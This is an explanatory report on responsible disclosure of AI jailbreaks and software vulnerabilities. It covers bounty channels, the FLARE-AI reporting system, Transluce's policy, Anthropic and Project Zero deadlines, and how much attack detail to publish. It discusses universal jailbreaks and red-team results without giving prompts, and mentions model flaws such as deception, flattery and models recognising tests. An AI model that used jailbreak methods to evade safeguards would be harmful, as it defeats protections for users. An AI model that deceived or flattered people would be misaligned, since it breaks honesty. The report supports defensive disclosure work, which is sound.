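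*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's own tests found 448 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two developers that pay for some jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI, did better, but four models are too few to establish that the payments were the reason. Those companies may simply spend more on safeguards.

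### Sending one report to several recipients

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models has to repeat much of this work for each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports with common rules for testers; broad disclosure programs with a safe harbor; and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect. This infrastructure would do for AI much of what a coordinator such as CERT/CC does for software.

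FLARE-AI implements the standard report and its distribution. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, coordinators and bug bounty platforms, between June and August 2025. Security researchers, who tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act. The 12 existing systems reflect the same conflict. OpenAI's security bounty form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53.

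FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. Answers to the opening questions determine which other fields appear, so someone reporting a biased answer doesn't have to describe an attacker. The software produces a report that people and computers can read. The reporter can download it without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and sends the report through their software interfaces or to their official email addresses. It doesn't store a copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone hoping to steal details of unpatched flaws.

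Delivering a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Several organizations have committed to accepting FLARE-AI reports, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of the experts they consulted were from North America and Europe. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare the filings that regulators require, so a company can't use it to meet a legal duty to report.

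Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database all accept anonymous reports. The AI Incident Database and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, collect cases to help people find patterns across products. Because both also allow public disclosure, a reporter with a working attack should normally contact the developers or a coordinator first and add the database entry later.

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. Its *Progress Update* (February 2026) confirms that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are therefore outside it, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading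 AI companies. The Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks members share or how quickly, so a researcher can't assume that telling one member will alert the others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. Participating developers would pay for the rewards. Companies would no longer grade their own failures, but they would have to agree to fund the clearinghouse and accept its grades.

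In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing as a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover (Quartz, 2026). A jailbreak that reveals only what existing tools provide scores low on added capability, even if it completely defeats the safeguards.

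### Transluce's two categories

Independent evaluators need their own disclosure policy, because a developer's bounty rules don't settle what outsiders should do with flaws the developer excludes. Transluce, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy.

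Transluce defines a *security vulnerability* more narrowly than most people would. The flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must meaningfully help malicious actors and enable them to cause concrete harm in the near term. A specific, feasible technical fix must also exist. The category includes conventional weaknesses and a small minority of the most serious safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks.

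Transluce generally tells the affected developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of that notice. It can agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. When a vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

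Most other problems with a model's conduct are *behavioral flaws*, such as flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public or keep people from choosing a safer product.

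The policy has five exceptions:

- **Information hazard.** Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
- **Evaluation integrity.** It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can later check whether a fix works.
- **Non-cooperating developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
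- **Binding agreements.** An NDA that Transluce signed to get special access may prevent it from following the policy. It promises to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

The definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so it excludes a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce's general practice of telling the developer first therefore doesn't apply to such a jailbreak, even though the developer could still watch for misuse, restrict the feature or withdraw the model. Withholding notice from a hostile developer may protect the evaluator, but it leaves that developer's customers exposed. In both cases the evaluator could ask a coordinator to pass on the warning.

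### Do behavioral flaws need advance notice?

The usual reason to delay publication, keeping attackers uninformed until there is a fix, doesn't apply when the finding is that a model flatters its users. Retraining the model may also take months, so giving the developer advance notice could delay a useful warning while the developer prepares its public response.

This argument works well for flattery, but less well for some other subjects on Transluce's list. If a study of extremism includes prompts that reliably make a model write recruitment material, recruiters could copy them, even though the study concerns the model's behavior. The test is whether publication would give someone a harmful method they didn't already have.

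Evaluators also can't easily judge how long a repair will take. Excessive flattery, for example, may require retraining, or it may come from a recent update that the developer can reverse in a day. Often only the developer knows which, so an evaluator who doesn't contact it because they assume there is no quick fix may be guessing. The developer might also spot a mistake in the study, such as testing an outdated version or using an unusual setting.

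Most behavioral flaws therefore don't justify an embargo, but it is usually worthwhile to give the developer a few days' notice to check the facts. The evaluator can set the publication date in advance and doesn't have to accept the developer's objections. The evaluator can skip the notice if the developer has retaliated against researchers before, or if people are being hurt and an immediate warning would help them.

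### A jailbreak that works on three developers' models

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that succeeds in 6 of 10 tries on each of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Where she can report it depends mostly on what it gets the models to do. The 60% success rate doesn't qualify it for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, because the program's 50% success threshold is for attacks that hijack someone else's agent.

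| What the jailbreak unlocks | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or easily found content | Out of scope | Email, without a reward | In-product feedback |
| Dangerous biology, across many requests | Private bounty, after an application and NDA | Open form, or private bounty after an application and NDA | In-product feedback |
| Help with cyberattacks | Possible case-by-case exception | Unpaid program for Fable 5, without an NDA | In-product feedback |

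If the jailbreak is dangerous, she should also report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which accepts reports of vulnerabilities in any company's system. CERT/CC has publicized jailbreaks before. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is its public notice about jailbreaks that affected several AI services. CERT/CC may also know whom to contact at Google, whose feedback button doesn't let her explain the method.

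Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the NDAs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties don't clearly allow a participant to report the same jailbreak to another developer. She should therefore notify all three developers and CERT/CC before joining either program, or get written permission to notify them after she joins. She may lose a reward by reporting through an open channel first, so she should ask about that too.

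Ten tries are enough to show that the jailbreak exists, but not to measure how often it works. With 6 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Even if the jailbreak worked only 40% of the time, about one in six such tests would show at least 6 successes. If she gets 60 successes in 100 tries, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

She also needs to say whether she repeated one request ten times, which measures how reliably the jailbreak works, or tried ten different requests, which shows how widely it works. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Succeeding on six of ten different requests would fall short, though a bounty may use another definition.

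Her report to each developer should contain:

- the exact model and version, the date, her location, and whether she used the website, the programming interface or another company's product
- the full prompts and settings, with the number of tries and successes for each model
- enough of the output to prove the harm, sent by a secure route if it is dangerous
- what the jailbreak adds to information or tools that are already available
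- who else she has told, whether anything is already public, and when she intends to publish
- any remedy she can suggest

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing a model's version and how it was accessed helps them find the cause of a problem, yet most forms record only the model's name. Information about publication helps them decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include it. A researcher can add these details to any report, even if the form has no field for them.

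When a developer tells her it has fixed the jailbreak, she should rerun the same prompts. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of one researcher's account, describes a jailbreak that Anthropic had marked "resolved" but that he found still worked with identical prompts. He said the company didn't answer his further reports. The summary gives only his side of the story. A dated record of her tests before and after the claimed fix would help her settle a similar dispute.

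Even if all three developers respond, other people will miss the warning. She hasn't tested SpaceXAI's models or the many open-weight ones, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers. She can send the report to more developers through FLARE-AI, but she should label their models as untested. Neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can reach everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so some may learn of the jailbreak only when she publishes.

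## Choosing the date of publication

Some people who run open-weight models will learn of the London researcher's jailbreak only when she publishes it, and so will some people who want to misuse it. Finders usually give the developer a deadline, then publish on that date whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, have both allowed 90 days. In November 2026 both announced that they would shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws, because AI has made it harder to keep a vulnerability secret.

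### What a deadline does

A deadline gives the finder leverage over the vendor. As Schneier argued, a vendor has little reason to pay for a fix until publicity would hurt it. A fixed date makes that publicity certain, but it also gives the vendor time to work before the details are public. Users get a fix sooner, or at least a warning that lets them switch off the product. Attackers who haven't found the flaw themselves must wait for the date, but can then read whatever the finder publishes.

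Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one software vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and that another released security updates twice as often because of the team's 90-day deadline. By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the team's reports within 90 days, according to figures quoted by Security Magazine. Project Zero had no comparison group, so some of these vendors might have sped up anyway. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

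A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", the period when a component's supplier has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products haven't shipped it. During that gap, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while owners of affected phones have no update to install. A deadline for the supplier does little to shorten this delay.

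### How AI changed the calculation

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) says older deadlines assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. It argues that both assumptions have failed because models now help write fixes and, if one model can find a bug, another probably can too. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this *rediscovery* but gives no rate.

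Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives Project Zero's two further reasons. Language models have cut the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working attack, so the team now assumes they need none. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

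Google's threat intelligence group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Exploitation of flaws that vendors didn't yet know about rose from 8 a month to 11, but the group thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

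These figures support faster patching more clearly than they support earlier publication. If attackers mostly work from patches and announcements, vendors and users need to act quickly once those appear. But publishing the details of an unfixed bug gives attackers the same help before users have a patch to install.

### The two sets of rules

Project Zero's new policy is called "Full X", where X is the number of days between report and publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for reports the company sends from January 1, 2027.

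| Situation | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 30 days | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Lower severity | 45 days | The same as for severe bugs |
| Attackers already exploiting the bug | 7 days | Google's separate policy, also 7 days |
| Vendor asks for more time | Possibly 14 days, if it is making progress | None, except occasionally for hardware |
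| Vendor doesn't reply | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days | The date stays the same |
| Vendor releases a patch | Full technical details about 30 days later | The date stays the same |

Anthropic's rules have more exceptions. The company will agree a separate timetable for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure, or flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It may also give a vendor seven more days when attackers are already exploiting a bug. The deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

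The two organizations also disagree about when to publish full details once a patch exists. Anthropic waits 30 days so that people have time to install the patch. Project Zero used to do the same but dropped the delay because attackers can study the patch immediately. It also argues that another month of silence may give users a false sense of security.

Google Project Zero's new policy initially delays publication for bugs that vendors fix quickly. Under its previous *90+30 policy*, the details of a bug patched on day 47 came out on day 77. They now come out on day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication or someone else has already published them. The new policy will become stricter for these vendors as the deadline falls to 60 and then 30 days.

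Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its old deadline. In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten reports that were more than 90 days old but still unpublished. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity reports remain overdue and gives their maintainers 30 more days. Vendors have less reason to believe a finder's deadline when they have seen it miss earlier ones.

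### Why they disagree about severity

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes Project Zero's argument that a vulnerability's severity affects how much it harms users, but not how likely attackers are to discover it. If deadlines exist because bugs eventually stop being secret, minor and serious bugs should have the same deadline. A single deadline also saves the team from arguing with vendors about severity ratings. Project Zero can use one partly because it tries to report only bugs of substantial severity.

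Anthropic reports bugs of every severity. It doesn't explain why it has two deadlines, but they make sense as a way to ration a maintainer's time. The expected harm from a bug depends on both the chance that attackers find it and the damage they can do with it. A maintainer who receives ten reports and can fix only four this month should start with the most damaging bugs.

Project Zero's premise is also open to doubt, because attackers choose where to search. Google's threat intelligence group found that half of the vulnerabilities it identified as likely discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It attributes the difference largely to researchers directing AI agents at sensitive parts of systems. Attackers would presumably do the same, so they could find severe bugs sooner.

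Anthropic generally accepts maintainers' judgment on severity, which gives them a reason to dispute its ratings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Many reports could therefore move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one.

### A bug reported on January 4, 2027

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity software bug on January 4, 2027, and the vendor doesn't fix it. Anthropic would publish 30 days later, on February 3. If Google Project Zero had reported the bug, also on January 4, its 90-day deadline would fall on April 4. Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), also counts the day after the report as day one.

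Several events could change Anthropic's date:

- If the vendor hasn't replied by January 19, Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator, but the deadline remains February 3.
- If the vendor is making progress and asks for more time, Anthropic may wait until February 17.
- If the maintainer persuades Anthropic that the bug is only of medium severity, the deadline becomes February 18, a day later than the extension would allow.
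- If the vendor releases a patch on January 20, Anthropic would normally publish full details on February 19.
- If attackers were already exploiting the bug when Anthropic reported it, the deadline would be January 11.

Project Zero's date would still be April 4 in the first four cases. If it applies the deadline in force on the day of the report, its change to 60 days would make a bug it reports on February 2 public on April 3, one day before the bug it reported four weeks earlier.

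### How much secrecy is worth

A simple model shows why rediscovery favors a shorter deadline. Assume that other people find a given bug at a constant daily rate, *r*. The chance that at least one of them has found it after *t* days is:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

As an illustration, suppose that other people find a third of bugs again within 90 days. Then exp(−90r) = 2/3, so *r* is about 0.0045 per day. The model gives these results:

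| Days after the report | Share of bugs found again |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 45 | 18% |
| 60 | 24% |
| 90 | 33% |

The one-third figure is similar to an estimate by Douglas Bagnall, who works on Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he wrote that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. That is one person's impression of one project, and he gave no time window. The model's probability of rediscovery within 30 days would be 3% if those repeat reports arrived over a year and 58% if they arrived within two weeks.

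Duplicate reports don't show how often attackers find the same bugs, since attackers don't report them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives broader evidence of rediscovery, stating that the company's bounty program receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It doesn't say how much total reports grew, so duplicates' share of the total may have increased much less.

Assuming that attackers find bugs at a constant rate is another simplification. Some bugs are easy for any model to find, while others take a lot of compute. If attackers find most of the easy bugs in the first week, even a 30-day deadline is too late for those, while the hard ones may stay secret for much longer than 90 days. The rate may also rise as models improve.

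Even if the one-third figure is right, a shorter deadline doesn't necessarily make users safer. A bug might take 90 days to fix whatever the finder does. If nobody else has found it by day 30, waiting for the fix leaves a 24% chance that someone will find it in the next 60 days, while publishing on day 30 reveals it to everyone 60 days before the fix.

The shorter deadline therefore has to make vendors fix bugs faster. If every bug would take 90 days to fix under the old deadline, these figures imply that the 30-day deadline must get more than about 76% of bugs fixed by day 30. Otherwise, at least as many bugs would become known to outsiders before they are fixed. Some people who rediscover a bug won't exploit it, which would raise that threshold, but publication also lets users protect themselves, which would lower it.

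Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero said that volunteer-run projects fixed every bug the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. These projects were already that fast under the old policy, so a shorter deadline wouldn't speed them up much. It matters more for slower vendors, including Google itself. Project Zero reported flaws in Pixel phones to Google's Android team in November 2025, and the patch arrived 71 days later, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Under a 30-day deadline, the details would have been public for almost six weeks before the patch.

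### The burden on maintainers

The vendors Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden change would expose bugs while they were still learning to fix them more quickly. They also said it could make them fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by introducing the 30-day deadline in stages. ITPro reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks the pressure will eventually make maintainers "burn out and give up".

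A disclosure deadline can expire while a project is not handling reports. Many programs rely on curl, a tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would not handle vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, except from customers with paid support. OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях* attributes the pause to exhaustion after four months of heavy reporting. A 30-day deadline on a report sent on July 1 would have expired on July 31, before the project resumed handling reports.

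Large companies are also struggling with automated reports. On October 1, Google's reward program for open-source software stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code of the company's own projects. Google said that automated reports had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid, according to Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*.

Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with them before it sends many reports, and by including a proposed patch where possible. It also offers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings without human review to projects that have asked for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that these findings have no mandatory deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

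The findings vary in quality. Professional testers judged 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner: 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Stenberg's experience was much worse. Of the Anthropic reports to curl, he published 34. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers have to read bad reports before dismissing them, so a deadline on unchecked findings would leave them less time for the real bugs.

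### Has anyone fixed Anthropic's bugs?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects and publishes the totals on a dashboard. As of November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these findings and patched 629, or 12% of those reported.

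The share of reports patched so far may understate the share of real bugs that maintainers eventually fix. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reported findings, but Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers and says these may include false positives. Many reports were also too recent for a fix. On May 22, a dashboard figure quoted on the Openwall (2026) mailing list showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The patched share has roughly doubled since then, although the comparison is inexact because Anthropic has removed some duplicates from its totals.

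VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes. It says maintainers fixed 15 more bugs between September 8 and November 2, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 fixes include those 217 and every other finding for which maintainers have released a patch.

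The other 412 are probably bugs whose details Anthropic hasn't yet published, because the ledger names a project only when the disclosure period ends. This would also explain why the ledger marked only 27 findings as fixed in June, though Anthropic had counted 97 patches in May. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of how many bugs have been fixed, while VulnCheck's is closer to what outsiders can check. Neither figure shows how many users have installed the patches.

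Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore little evidence that other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait, though VulnCheck also treats them as such. VulnCheck's June analysis found better evidence of rediscovery: several patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL bug for which another group, AISLE, had already supplied a fix.

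VulnCheck's broader criticism still holds after these corrections. More than 4,400 reported findings still had no known patch, and Anthropic had confirmed other bugs that it lacked the capacity to report. A deadline begins only when the maintainer receives a report, so a shorter deadline doesn't help with bugs still in Anthropic's queue. Garrity estimated in June that clearing the queue at the existing pace would take about 2.4 years. Other people could find many of the bugs in that time.

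Maintainers might fix a larger share of reported findings if those findings were checked better first. According to Cornelißen's own project, which checks each finding and supplies proof before reporting it, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But it deals with only 15 projects, so it can give each one much more attention.

### Should AI-found bugs stay secret at all?

On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that he was tempted to stop embargoing bugs found with language models, on the assumption that others could easily find them too. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on what people typed about secret bugs, and thought maintainers should avoid using those services to write patches during an embargo.

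Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the cost of finding a bug matters, because a bug found with a small model on a home computer is much easier to rediscover than one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought leaks through new models were not the main concern, since training takes longer than 14 days, the longest embargo for issues disclosed to these lists. His main objection was that AI speeds up reporting more than repair. Ending embargoes wouldn't produce any patches, and it would interrupt maintainers with emergencies that could have waited.

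Stanley's precaution about AI services conflicts with the argument for shorter deadlines. Anthropic expects models to help maintainers write fixes faster, but maintainers who follow Stanley's advice can't use an outside model on a bug until it is public. They could instead run a model on their own machines, although it might be less capable.

Clemens Lang supported Stanley's view with evidence that independent groups using language models were reporting the same bugs during embargoes. Bagnall made his remark about Samba in reply to Lang, but he also saw a reason to keep coordinating fixes, because language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or announcement. If one supplier patches early, attackers can use its patch against everyone else. He suggested that projects whose users update automatically may not need the same process as those whose users spend months planning an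 upgrade.

Other maintainers have since adopted parts of Stanley's proposal. Hackaday reported in May that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, treats any bug that AI finds as public by definition. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl would handle low- and medium-severity bugs in public and keep only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years were below high severity, so the change lets outsiders help with most of the work. It could also expose a serious bug that someone misjudges as minor, but reporters who are unsure can still ask curl privately.

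Curl's rule seems more sensible than Torvalds's for most software. Keeping a bug secret takes effort, and maintainers can reserve secrecy for bugs that would do serious harm if attackers found them first. Torvalds's rule suits a project with many skilled developers watching its public lists, but under it a product with slow updates could leave its users exposed for months.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, news of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked early. Some experts later thought people had exaggerated the danger, according to ITPro, but the leak still shows why a finder and vendor should agree at the start what they will do if news gets out. They can decide who will issue a warning, what users should switch off and whether to release an unfinished fix. If someone else publishes details first, Project Zero's policy allows it to publish its own, and Anthropic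 may shorten its wait after a patch.

### When a model flaw has no known fix

There may be no known fix for the London researcher's jailbreak, but a deadline can still make the developer decide what else to do before publication. The developer could filter requests, watch for accounts using the attack, restrict a feature or withdraw the model. Project Zero wants software vendors to make similar plans for bugs they can't patch in time, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable code.

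Extending the deadline is useful if the developer can explain what it will do with the extra time. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploited the design of computer processors, and fixing them required work by many companies. An AI developer has a reasonable case for a shorter extension if it needs six weeks to build and test a filter, but not if it can say only that jailbreaks are difficult to prevent, because then its users will be no safer when the extension ends.

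Delaying publication also helps more when few other jailbreaks work. FAR.AI found hundreds in Grok 4.5, so keeping another one secret would barely slow an attacker. A dangerous jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in which FAR.AI found none, would be much harder for attackers to replace, and the developer could use the delay to block it for every user at once.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do that. Before publishing, the researcher can still warn companies that host the model, since they may be able to add their own filters.

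None of the software deadlines applies to this case, and Transluce's usual 60 days applies only to vulnerabilities with a feasible fix. If the researcher reports her jailbreak on January 4, she could set February 3 as the publication date and ask each developer to say by January 19 what protection it can offer. She could then agree to one extension for a specific measure with a completion date. If a developer offers nothing, she can still tell the public on February 3 that the jailbreak exists and which models it affects, and withhold the prompts that make it work.

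## Choosing how much detail to publish

If the London researcher withholds her prompts on February 3, readers have to trust her claim that the jailbreak works. Publishing more detail would let them check the claim but could also help someone misuse the jailbreak.

| What the finder publishes | What readers can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing from the finder |
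| The type of flaw and the affected models | Very little, unless the developer confirms it | Knowledge that an attack exists and roughly where to look |
| Results without the attack inputs | The study's design and statistics, but not the attacks themselves | Which kinds of attack work best |
| A summary, with full detail for vetted people | Whatever the vetted people report | The same as from the summary, unless someone leaks the rest |
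| Full detail after a delay | Everything in the end, unless a fix prevents a rerun | A method that a fix may have made useless |
| Full detail immediately | Everything | A working method |

### What readers lose without the attack inputs

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with known types of jailbreak. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11% without an attack to 19% with one. The paper reports which kinds of attack worked best but withholds the prompts, templates and code. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence.

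Readers can use these results to see which attacks need the most attention, but they can't tell what some of the numbers mean. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Those models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The AI judges that scored the answers may also have made mistakes, since Maple and colleagues found they tended to label safe answers unsafe. Someone with the prompts and answers could investigate, but most readers don't have access to them.

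Vetted access lets a few outsiders check a finding on everyone's behalf. But choosing them raises the same fairness question as developers' special access programs, and each additional person increases the risk of a leak.

A finder can also test whether the public version reveals too much. Before publishing *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave the affected companies at least six weeks' notice, removed attack strings, code and key details, and watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper. Anyone repeating that check now should also give the paper to an AI agent, since attackers can do the same.

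### When to publish the details

Full publication lets other people repeat a test, find mistakes in it and try it on models the finder never examined. It also makes a flaw harder to dismiss. Schneier's complaint about software vendors could also apply to a developer that denies an unpublished jailbreak works. Businesses that use a model can test their own products with the published prompts and decide whether to switch those products off.

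The main argument for withholding details is that a jailbreak can be ready to use as soon as someone publishes it. Turning a software bug into an attack often takes skill, but almost anyone can copy a prompt. With open-weight models, the danger can also last indefinitely. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that an international network of government evaluators agrees others should be able to repeat an evaluation, which favors publishing more, but considers what information to share an open question.

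How much detail to publish depends largely on whether attackers would learn the method anyway. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, argues that hiding the method would provide little security because anyone with ordinary access to the model could use it. That confuses using an attack with discovering it, since few of the people who could use the method would find it on their own.

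Evidence that attackers already have the method is a more convincing reason to publish it. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces the text of a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it. Its justification is that jailbreakers already share such prompts widely, so publication was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attack.

Finders can be too quick to dismiss a flaw as already known. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds the exact prompts that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI because they could help attackers. It gave the three companies no advance notice, on the grounds that the general techniques were already known. But the exact prompts could also help the companies block the attacks, and sending them privately would have taken little effort.

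Full publication is usually best when an attack is already circulating, when the developer has blocked it for everyone, or when nobody uses the affected system. It is also reasonable when the worst result is an offensive joke. The finder should withhold the attack inputs when they would help someone cause serious harm, few people could discover them on their own, and no fix can reach most users. The case for publishing is stronger if users must see the inputs to protect themselves, but a warning to stop using a feature can usually leave the inputs out.

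A researcher who finds a jailbreak that gets models to provide dangerous biological information could publish the type of attack, the affected models and her success rate on each. She could give the prompts to the developers and to an independent tester willing to confirm the result publicly. If the developers later block the jailbreak, she can publish the prompts, unless they still work on open-weight models. She would have little reason to withhold prompts that only make a model swear.

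### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

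Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners, mostly universities, which studied misuse, bias and ways to detect AI-written text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes long negotiations over access, which often required a legal agreement. The researchers found people discussing misuse online but little sign that anyone was building tools for it. They warned, however, that states and sophisticated criminals are harder to observe.

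OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may not have prevented any harm, because the model may never have been as dangerous as OpenAI feared. Other people could also end the delay by publishing similar models. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. One student decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work once the smaller model and its description were public. They recommended that laboratories communicate more before publishing, because OpenAI hadn't known how close others were to building something similar.

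Developers still release some models in stages, often by offering access through their own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Some developers also still give selected partners early access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

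### Agreeing on details with OpenAI and Google

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could reconstruct the final layer of some commercial models by analyzing their responses to many queries. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. The final layer is a small part of a model, but it reveals the model's width, a measure of its size that companies often keep secret.

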